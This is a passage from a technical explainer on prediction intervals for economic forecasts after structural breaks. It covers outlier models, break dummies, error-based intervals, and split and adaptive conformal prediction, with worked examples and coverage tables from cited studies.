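Carriero and colleagues therefore added a temporary component to the volatility. In most months it has no effect, but occasionally it multiplies the standard deviation of a variable's shock by a number between 2 and 20, for that month only. Their preferred version also gives the ordinary shocks heavier tails than the normal distribution. This version forecast −20% for May, close to the standard stochastic-volatility model's forecast, but with much narrower intervals, because the temporary component accounted for most of April's surprise.

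Allowing for outliers does little harm to forecasts in calm periods. In the version with normal shocks, the prior rate is one outlier per variable every four years. At that rate, a 95% interval is about 8% wider than it would be without outliers. It would still miss about four outliers in five, because outliers have only a 2% probability and the interval can leave out 5% of outcomes. In the 1975–2017 comparison, the preferred version did about as well as standard stochastic volatility at short horizons and up to 15% better two years ahead.

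Dropping the extreme observations is simpler, and there are two ways to do it. The forecaster can exclude April only when estimating the coefficients, in which case April's figure still enters the next forecast as the latest value of a predictor. Or the forecaster can treat April's figure as missing, which also replaces that value with an estimate. Carriero and colleagues treated as missing every observation more than five times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) from the median.

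The forecasts then looked sensible, but Carriero and colleagues warned in the first version of their paper that this method leads to "strikingly tight predictive densities". The model is estimated without the outliers, so it assigns almost no probability to another one. Adding a separate dummy variable for each pandemic month made the distributions even tighter. In some cases, though, such as unemployment forecasts made in late 2020, the missing-data intervals were wider than those of the preferred outlier model.

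The narrow distributions fitted the outcomes poorly. From March 2020 to February 2021, the outlier model with normal shocks gave the data the highest probability, and the preferred version came second. The missing-data model's total log score was about 950 points below that of standard stochastic volatility. Between 1985 and 2007, when there were few outliers, standard stochastic volatility fitted best.

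In the growth regression, treating the second quarter of 2020 as missing would have given an interval of roughly −1% to 7% for the third quarter. That interval would also have missed the rebound by more than 20 percentage points.

### Adding a known break to the equation

If the forecaster knows when a break happened, for example because a government changed a law or ordered a lockdown, the equation can include a step variable that is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. In the intercept-only regression, the new mean is then estimated from only the new observations, while the error variance is still estimated from the whole sample. With 100 old observations, the interval's half-width is 2.81 standard deviations after one new observation and 2.08 after ten. Coverage is 95% from the second forecast after the break onwards if the mean shifted all at once and nothing else changed.

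If something else did change, the step variable can make the forecasts worse. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted an autoregression to monthly UK GDP in 2019 and 2020 and used it to forecast the next 18 months. Without any terms for the lockdowns, the model forecast well despite fitting badly. When they added step variables and one-month dummies, it fitted closely, but its forecasts were very bad.

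A likely reason is that the lockdowns also changed how GDP depended on its previous value. In an autoregression with intercept $\gamma$ and slope $\rho$, the long-run mean is $\gamma/(1-\rho)$. With the intercept fixed at 2.1, raising the slope from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the mean from 3 to 4.2. A step variable captures the new level but keeps one slope for both periods, which is wrong for the new one. The plain autoregression does better partly by accident, because the shift it leaves out pushes its estimated slope towards 1 and makes it behave like a model in differences.

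Castle and colleagues suggest finding the steps with a strict statistical test, then adding the product of each step and the lagged outcome to the regression, and keeping the terms that matter. This can markedly improve forecasts if the slope has changed, but it depends on dating the steps accurately.

*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* replaces the step with a gradual, S-shaped shift for breaks that take months to complete. The model multiplies the total shift by the fraction completed, and estimates the timing and speed of the transition from the data. The study applied it to Airbnb data from the pandemic, taking March 2020 as the known start of the break. The table adds longer horizons and a second kind of data to the coverage figures given earlier. Its figures are for nominal 80% intervals issued during the second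 half of 2020 and in January 2021.

| Data and horizon | No break term | Step variable | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from booking to stay, 1 month ahead | 53.6% | 66.1% | 79.6% |
| Time from booking to stay, 3 months ahead | 39.0% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Time from booking to stay, 6 months ahead | 43.8% | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| Length of stay, 1 month ahead | 66.7% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Length of stay, 6 months ahead | 81.0% | 80.3% | 78.2% |

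For booking times one month ahead, the step and gradual models had almost the same point accuracy, so the gradual model's gain in coverage came mainly from better interval widths. For lengths of stay, the step model's coverage was closer to the nominal level one month ahead, and its point errors were smaller overall. The share of stays of 28 nights or more jumped in mid-2020 and then partly fell back, but the gradual model's S-shaped curve can only rise.

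Adding flexibility elsewhere in the equation reduced coverage. In the gradual model, each transformed share depends only on its own past. When every share could also depend on the past of all the others, which added 144 parameters, coverage one month ahead fell from 79.6% to 44.6%.

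## Setting the width from past forecast errors

A forecaster can set an interval's width from the errors of earlier forecasts instead of the coefficient covariance. This also works for averaged or judgemental forecasts, which have no formula for the width, and it allows for flaws in the model. But past errors help predict the size of the next one only while their distribution stays the same, so the first interval after a break fails much as the textbook interval does.

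### Intervals from a record of errors

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, describe how to set an interval's width from past forecast errors. The forecaster fits the model to a window of, say, 30 observations, forecasts the next one and records the error. The forecaster then moves the window forward by one observation and repeats these steps to the end of the sample. For a 95% interval, the forecaster adds the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the recorded errors to the new forecast. If past forecasts were too low on average, the quantiles shift the interval upwards.

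Lee and Scholtes compared these intervals with formula-based ones on simulated series of 120 observations. The table shows the coverage of nominal 80% intervals.

| Situation | Steps ahead | Formula | Past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, normal shocks | 1 | 79% | 78% |
| Correct model, skewed shocks | 1 | 89% | 78% |
| Every forecast too high by one standard deviation of the shocks | 1 | 59% | 78% |
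| Random walk, modelled as an autoregression | 10 | 67% | 71% |
| Autoregression, modelled as a random walk | 10 | 92% | 76% |

Intervals based on past forecast errors had more reliable coverage when the model was wrong and little disadvantage when it was right. The pattern was similar for 95% intervals, though the advantage was somewhat smaller.

The third row resembles a location shift, but its bias was present throughout the record, so the quantiles include it. A bias that began last quarter has contributed at most one error. Lee and Scholtes prove that, for any forecasting model, coverage approaches the nominal level in long samples provided the process generating the data is stationary. A structural break violates that condition.

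They also rule out expanding windows, because the early forecasts use fewer observations than the next forecast will and so have larger estimation errors. In the growth regression, the larger errors make the next interval only about 0.5% too wide if the record begins after 107 quarters and ends after 207.

Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, applied the idea to forecasts of annual GDP growth. For Germany, they had 1,307 forecast errors from ten institutions, covering 1991 to 2022. They let the error distribution depend on the forecast horizon but assumed it was otherwise constant over time. Their 80% intervals covered between 78% and 81% of outcomes, depending on how they modelled the distribution. For a forecast made in mid-September, the interval extended about 0.3 percentage points either side of the forecast for the current year and 2.0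 points for the next.

That is weak evidence about breaks. To test the intervals for a given year, Krüger and Plett used errors from all the other years, including errors from later years that no forecaster could have known at the time. The 1,307 errors also come from only 32 years, and errors for the same year tend to be similar. The intervals failed in 2020, when forecasts made before mid-March were far too high and some made mid-year were too low.

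A shorter record adapts faster but gives less stable quantiles. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2025) discusses the choice of record length for intervals around the International Monetary Fund's growth and inflation forecasts. It uses quantiles of the absolute errors, which makes better use of a short record but assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. With signed errors and few observations, a narrow interval could exclude its own point forecast.

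Quantiles also react less to an extreme observation than the root mean squared errors behind the Federal Reserve's bands. Suppose a record of 40 growth errors contains one pandemic error of −33 points, and the other 39 have a standard deviation of 2 points. A 95% interval based on the root mean squared error would have a half-width of 10.9 points. An interval based on the appropriate quantile, here the second-largest absolute error, would typically have a half-width of about 4.5 points, compared with 3.9 without the outlier.

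### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes the choice of quantile exact. In the split version, which Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, describe, the forecaster fits the model on one part of the data and measures its absolute errors on another. The half-width is the $k$-th smallest of these $n$ errors, where

$$k = \lceil 0.95\,(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 errors, $k$ is 96.

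The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the $n$ past errors and the next one is equally probable. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so the probability that it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest past error is $k/(n+1)$. With $n = 100$ and $k = 96$, that is 96/101, or 95.05%. The argument does not require normal shocks or a correct model.

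Exchangeability fails after a break because the next error is likely to be larger than most of the old ones. Suppose the mean rises by three standard deviations and the forecaster leaves the forecast unchanged, which isolates the effect of the errors. With 100 old errors and the quantiles set to their expected values, the first interval after the break has 15% coverage. Coverage rises to 48% after ten new errors and 90% after 100.

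### Favouring recent errors, and updating the regression too

A weighted version discounts older errors by a forgetting factor $\rho$ and sets the half-width so that errors no larger than it carry 95% of the total weight. In the same example, with $\rho = 0.95$, coverage is 78% after five new errors and 88% after ten. But by then the half-width is 4.2 standard deviations, because the forecast has not moved.

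It is therefore better to update the regression as well. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) tested this with nominal 90% intervals. In one simulation of 2,000 observations, the coefficients changed abruptly twice. Each change gave the old equation an extra error with a standard deviation 3.7 times that of the shocks.

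Intervals from a regression on all past data covered 84.4% of outcomes when their width was set from equally weighted past errors. Giving recent errors more weight raised coverage to 89.1%, but the average interval was 7.13 wide, compared with 3.29 for a forecaster who knew the true coefficients. Adding a forgetting factor to the regression as well raised coverage to 90.3% and reduced the average width to 4.20. When nothing changed, the methods' widths were within 2% of one another, but the forgetting factor was mild, with an effective memory of about 111 observations.

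The methods did worse on short records. On 731 days of bike rentals with a strong upward trend, the version that favoured recent data in both places covered 86.2% of outcomes, compared with 74.0% for the version that weighted all data equally. In quarterly data, a memory of 111 observations would span almost 28 years.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in 2021. It changes the width in response to hits and misses. In the version that Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse, the half-width $q_t$ of a 95% interval follows

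$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(Z_t - 0.05),$$

where $Z_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and $\eta$ is a step size that the forecaster chooses. A miss widens the interval by $0.95\eta$ on each side and a hit narrows it by $0.05\eta$, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss.

Here are five quarters of growth forecasts with a step size of 1 percentage point:

| Quarter | Half-width | Forecast error | Result | Next half-width |
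|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.2 | Hit | 3.95 |
| 2 | 3.95 | −5.0 | Miss | 4.90 |
| 3 | 4.90 | −6.0 | Miss | 5.85 |
| 4 | 5.85 | 2.0 | Hit | 5.80 |
| 5 | 5.80 | −1.0 | Hit | 5.75 |

The half-width rose by 1.75 points in total. There were two misses, and at a 5% rate the expected number in five quarters is 0.25, so the excess was also 1.75. The two always match when the step size is 1. Adding up the updates over $T$ quarters cancels all the intermediate half-widths:

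$$q_{T+1} - q_1 = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T}(Z_t - 0.05).$$

Dividing by $\eta T$ gives

$$\text{share of misses} - 0.05 = \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T}.$$

If no forecast error can exceed $B$, the half-width can't grow without limit, because an interval with a half-width of $B$ or more always hits and then narrows. Nor can it fall far below zero, because an interval with a negative half-width contains nothing, so it misses and then widens. The half-width therefore stays between $-0.05\eta$ and $B + 0.95\eta$, and if it starts between 0 and $B$,

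$$\left|\,\text{share of misses} - 0.05\,\right| \le \frac{B+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the process does, including after any number of breaks.

The bound can be very loose. With errors of up to 33 points, as in 2020, and a step size of 1, it guarantees a share of misses within one percentage point of 5% only after 3,400 quarters. The exact equation is more useful. With the same step size, if the half-width has moved from 4 to 5 points after 100 quarters, there have been exactly six misses.

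Gibbs and Candès's original version adjusts the nominal miss rate instead of the width, then takes the corresponding quantile of past errors. This sometimes requires an infinite interval. Lai and Raskutti show that if the forecaster limits intervals to a finite maximum width, misses at that maximum add a correction to the sum. The long-run guarantee then holds only if these corrections become negligible on average.

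Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, adapt the method to forecasts several quarters ahead from a model that the forecaster keeps re-estimating. They adjust the upper and lower limits separately, so repeated misses on one side move only that limit, which helps when forecasts are biased. But forecasting further ahead adds a further delay, because the result of a forecast four quarters ahead arrives four quarters later. At that horizon, the intervals for the first four quarters after an unforeseen break were all issued before the break. Their guarantee also concerns coverage averaged over time, separately for each horizon.

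### A guarantee about the average, not the next interval

The derivation of ACI's guarantee works for any sequence of hits and misses and doesn't use the probability that a particular interval will contain its outcome, so the guarantee cannot ensure conditional coverage.

Suppose mean growth shifts by 6 points, or three standard deviations, and the forecast does not adjust. If the half-width starts at 4 points and the step size is 1, the first interval has 16% coverage. As long as each interval misses, coverage rises to 30%, 48%, 66% and 82% over the next four quarters. After five misses in a row, the half-width is 8.75 points. If re-estimation then removes the bias, the interval is far too wide, and the half-width needs at least 95 hits, or almost 24 years, to return to 4 points.

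A larger step size speeds up the response to a break and tightens the long-run bound, but it also makes the width fluctuate more when nothing has changed. Gui and colleagues ask how much of this fluctuation is unavoidable. Even perfect 95% intervals do not miss exactly 5% of the time, and the chance variation in the number of misses grows with the length of the record. With a constant step size, ACI keeps the excess number of misses within a fixed limit however long the record gets. It must therefore offset chance variation by widening intervals that were already correct after unlucky misses and narrowing them after a run of hits.

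Suppose a forecaster requires that, for every possible sequence of outcomes, the share of misses after $T$ forecasts be within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of its target. Gui and colleagues then consider independent data from an unchanging process and add up the distances between each interval's conditional coverage and the nominal level. They prove that the smallest total any method can guarantee grows in proportion to

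$$T^{\max(1/2,\;\beta)} .$$

If $\beta$ is at most 1/2, the total grows no faster than for split conformal prediction, which has no long-run guarantee when the process changes. If $\beta$ is larger, the requirement makes individual intervals worse. ACI with a constant step size has $\beta = 1$, so the average error in its conditional coverage never shrinks to zero.

Gui and colleagues' method achieves the best possible rate by following split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the number of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range. ACI with a gradually shrinking step size also reduces the fluctuations, but for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 its total error grows faster than necessary. These results describe how fast error grows in long records, and don't show which method would do better over 100 quarters.

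### Breaks announced in advance

The date of a possible break is sometimes public beforehand, for example when a regulator has announced a new rule. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied how a forecaster should use that date. The study used 90% intervals around forecasts from models fitted once and never updated.

Li compares two ways to restart after a break. The first discards all errors from before the break and sets the half-width at the 90% quantile of the new ones. The second restarts ACI from the quantile of all errors so far and, in its main version, temporarily takes larger steps.

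Discarding old errors improves the next interval. If the new errors are independent, the expected distance between the interval's coverage and 90% shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of errors since the break. Halving the distance takes four times as many errors. Li proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it uses the date of the break, because two error distributions can differ near the quantile and still be almost impossible to tell apart from a few observations.

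Restarting ACI brings the share of misses over a finished period close to 10%. The gap shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1}$, where $n$ is now the number of forecasts in the period, which follows from the same cancelling sum as before. This result requires bounded errors. If the forecaster sets a minimum width, the total that the minimum adds to the half-width must also be limited. Restarting suits an auditor checking last year's record, but someone who must act on the next forecast is better off discarding old errors.

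Simulation results were consistent with both rates. After the mean shifted by five standard deviations, Li measured how far each method's coverage was from 90% at the 50th forecast. The average distance was 3.5 percentage points for the method that discarded old errors, 6.5 for restarted ACI and 8.1 for ordinary ACI. The best method that did not use the break date, a combination of ACI runs with different step sizes, was 5.2 points off. When no break occurred, the method that discarded old errors was 3.6 points off, compared with 1.7 for the best alternative.

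The methods ranked differently on the share of misses. Over the first 50 forecasts after a shift of two standard deviations, that share was on average 0.8 points from its target with restarted ACI, 3.2 with ordinary ACI and 4.9 with the method that discarded old errors. However, restarted ACI's individual intervals stopped improving, and at the 5,000th forecast their coverage was still 6.5 points from 90% on average.

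Li then examined nine real changes in electricity markets and monetary policy, taking each date from the official announcement before looking at any prices. The table shows how a 90% interval performed if the forecaster held its width constant from the break onward. The last column gives the change in the 90% quantile of absolute errors, measured in standard deviations of the absolute errors before the break.

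| Announced change | First day | Outcomes covered afterwards | Change in quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, price cap | 1 January 2022 | 88.5% of 400 days | −0.09 |
| Texas, first change to reserve pricing | 1 March 2019 | 90.0% of 400 | −0.13 |
| Texas, second change to reserve pricing | 1 March 2020 | 89.3% of 400 | −0.01 |
| Texas, joint scheduling of energy and reserves | 5 December 2025 | 76.9% of 117 | 0.46 |
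| US interest rate decision (Treasury yields) | 16 March 2022 | 66.0% of 400 | 0.60 |
| Australia, five-minute settlement | 1 October 2021 | 51.5% of 400 | 2.52 |
| Australia, emergency price cap | 1 December 2022 | 99.0% of 400 | −1.67 |
| Australia, market price cap | 1 July 2025 | 89.5% of 275 | 0.02 |
| Eastern US, reserve pricing | 1 October 2022 | 98.0% of 400 | −1.29 |

In four cases coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90%, so an announced rule change does not always produce a break in the forecast errors. In two others the fixed interval became too wide.

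Of the nine changes, only Australia's switch to five-minute settlement was large enough for the predicted gain from restarted ACI to be detectable. For a shift of that size, Li's simulations predict that restarting would bring the share of misses about two percentage points closer to its target, and the data were sufficient to detect a difference of one point.

The settlement rule may not have caused most of the misses behind the 51.5% figure in the Australian case. Li compared each method's half-width at the 50th forecast after the switch with the errors of the following 351 days. The best method's half-width would have covered only about 45% of them, even though 49 days of errors under the new rules were already available. Errors must therefore have grown much larger later in the period, which ran to November 2022 and included that year's energy crisis. A restart on the rule's start date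 could not have adjusted the intervals for a later change.

The same case shows how different the two aims can be. Over all 400 days, the combination of ACI runs had a miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of 10%. But if a user had kept using the half-width from the 50th forecast, more than half of the later outcomes would have fallen outside the interval.

Restarting too often makes coverage worse. Li restarted at each of 38 US interest rate decisions, which were about 31 trading days apart on average. When Li discarded the old errors at each restart, coverage on the tenth day was 12.8 percentage points away from 90%, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 points for the five methods that ignored the dates.

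### Breaks with unknown dates

Without an announcement, the forecaster has to infer the break from the misses. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose a method that keeps the half-width fixed for a while and monitors the hits. For every recent stretch of $m$ forecasts, it computes

$$\frac{\left|\,\text{hits} - 0.95\,m\,\right|}{\sqrt{m}}$$

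and starts again with new errors if any of these values exceeds a threshold. While it detects no change, it recalculates the half-width at longer and longer intervals, each time from the errors since the last recalculation.

For independent data with $N$ breaks in $T$ forecasts, Liang and colleagues prove that the total distance between conditional and nominal coverage grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. At that rate, with ten times as many forecasts and the same number of breaks, the average distance per forecast would fall by about two-thirds. This version of the method requires a model trained on separate data. A second version lets the forecaster retrain the model but adds conditions on how much each new observation can change it.

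The proof uses a threshold of at least 28. A run of $m$ consecutive misses gives a value of $0.95\sqrt{m}$, so it would take almost 900 misses in a row to trigger a restart. A quarterly forecaster would need a far lower threshold, which the proof does not cover. For example, a threshold of 1.5 would trigger a restart after three consecutive misses, but chance alone would sometimes trigger one.

### Too few errors for a 95% interval

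The electricity studies had hundreds of daily observations after each break. A quarterly forecaster who discards the errors from before the break gets only four new ones a year, and the width of a 95% interval depends on the largest 5% of errors.

Split conformal prediction needs at least 19 errors to give a finite 95% interval, and collecting them takes almost five years. An 80% interval needs four errors and a 90% interval needs nine. Setting the upper and lower limits of the 95% interval separately, each with a 2.5% chance of a miss, requires 39. Even with enough errors, coverage is 95% only on average over possible samples, as the table shows for independent errors from an unchanging distribution.

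| Errors since the break | Years of quarterly data | Error that sets the half-width | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4¾ | Largest | 14% |
| 39 | 9¾ | Second largest | 9% |
| 99 | 24¾ | Fifth largest | 3% |

Li's method interpolates between observed forecast errors, so it gives finite intervals after two errors, but these intervals are too narrow at first. A 95% interval based on ten errors would cover about 87% of outcomes on average.

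Weighting does not avoid the problem. With $\rho = 0.95$, the latest error has 5% of the total weight, so one or two large recent errors can determine the half-width.

ACI can widen its intervals after a single miss, but at 95% it narrows them very slowly after hits. If the standard deviation of the growth shocks halves, the correct half-width falls from 3.9 to 2.0 percentage points. With a step size of 1 percentage point, ACI would need about 39 quarters without a miss to narrow its intervals that much. The original version can also widen them too much after a miss. With 40 past errors and a step size of 0.05, one miss lowers the nominal miss rate from 5% to 0.25%, and the next nine intervals are infinite.

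Assuming a shape for the error distribution reduces the data needed. Ten errors are enough for a usable 95% interval if the errors are normal. A forecaster who doubts normality can estimate the shape from the whole record and only the scale from recent errors. For example, if the 95% quantile of absolute errors has historically been 2.2 times their root mean square, the forecaster sets the interval's half-width to 2.2 times the root mean square of the last eight errors. This method assumes that the break changed the size of the errors but not the shape of their distribution. With eight normal errors, the estimated scale has a standard error of about 25%, and an interval 25% too narrow covers only 86% of outcomes.
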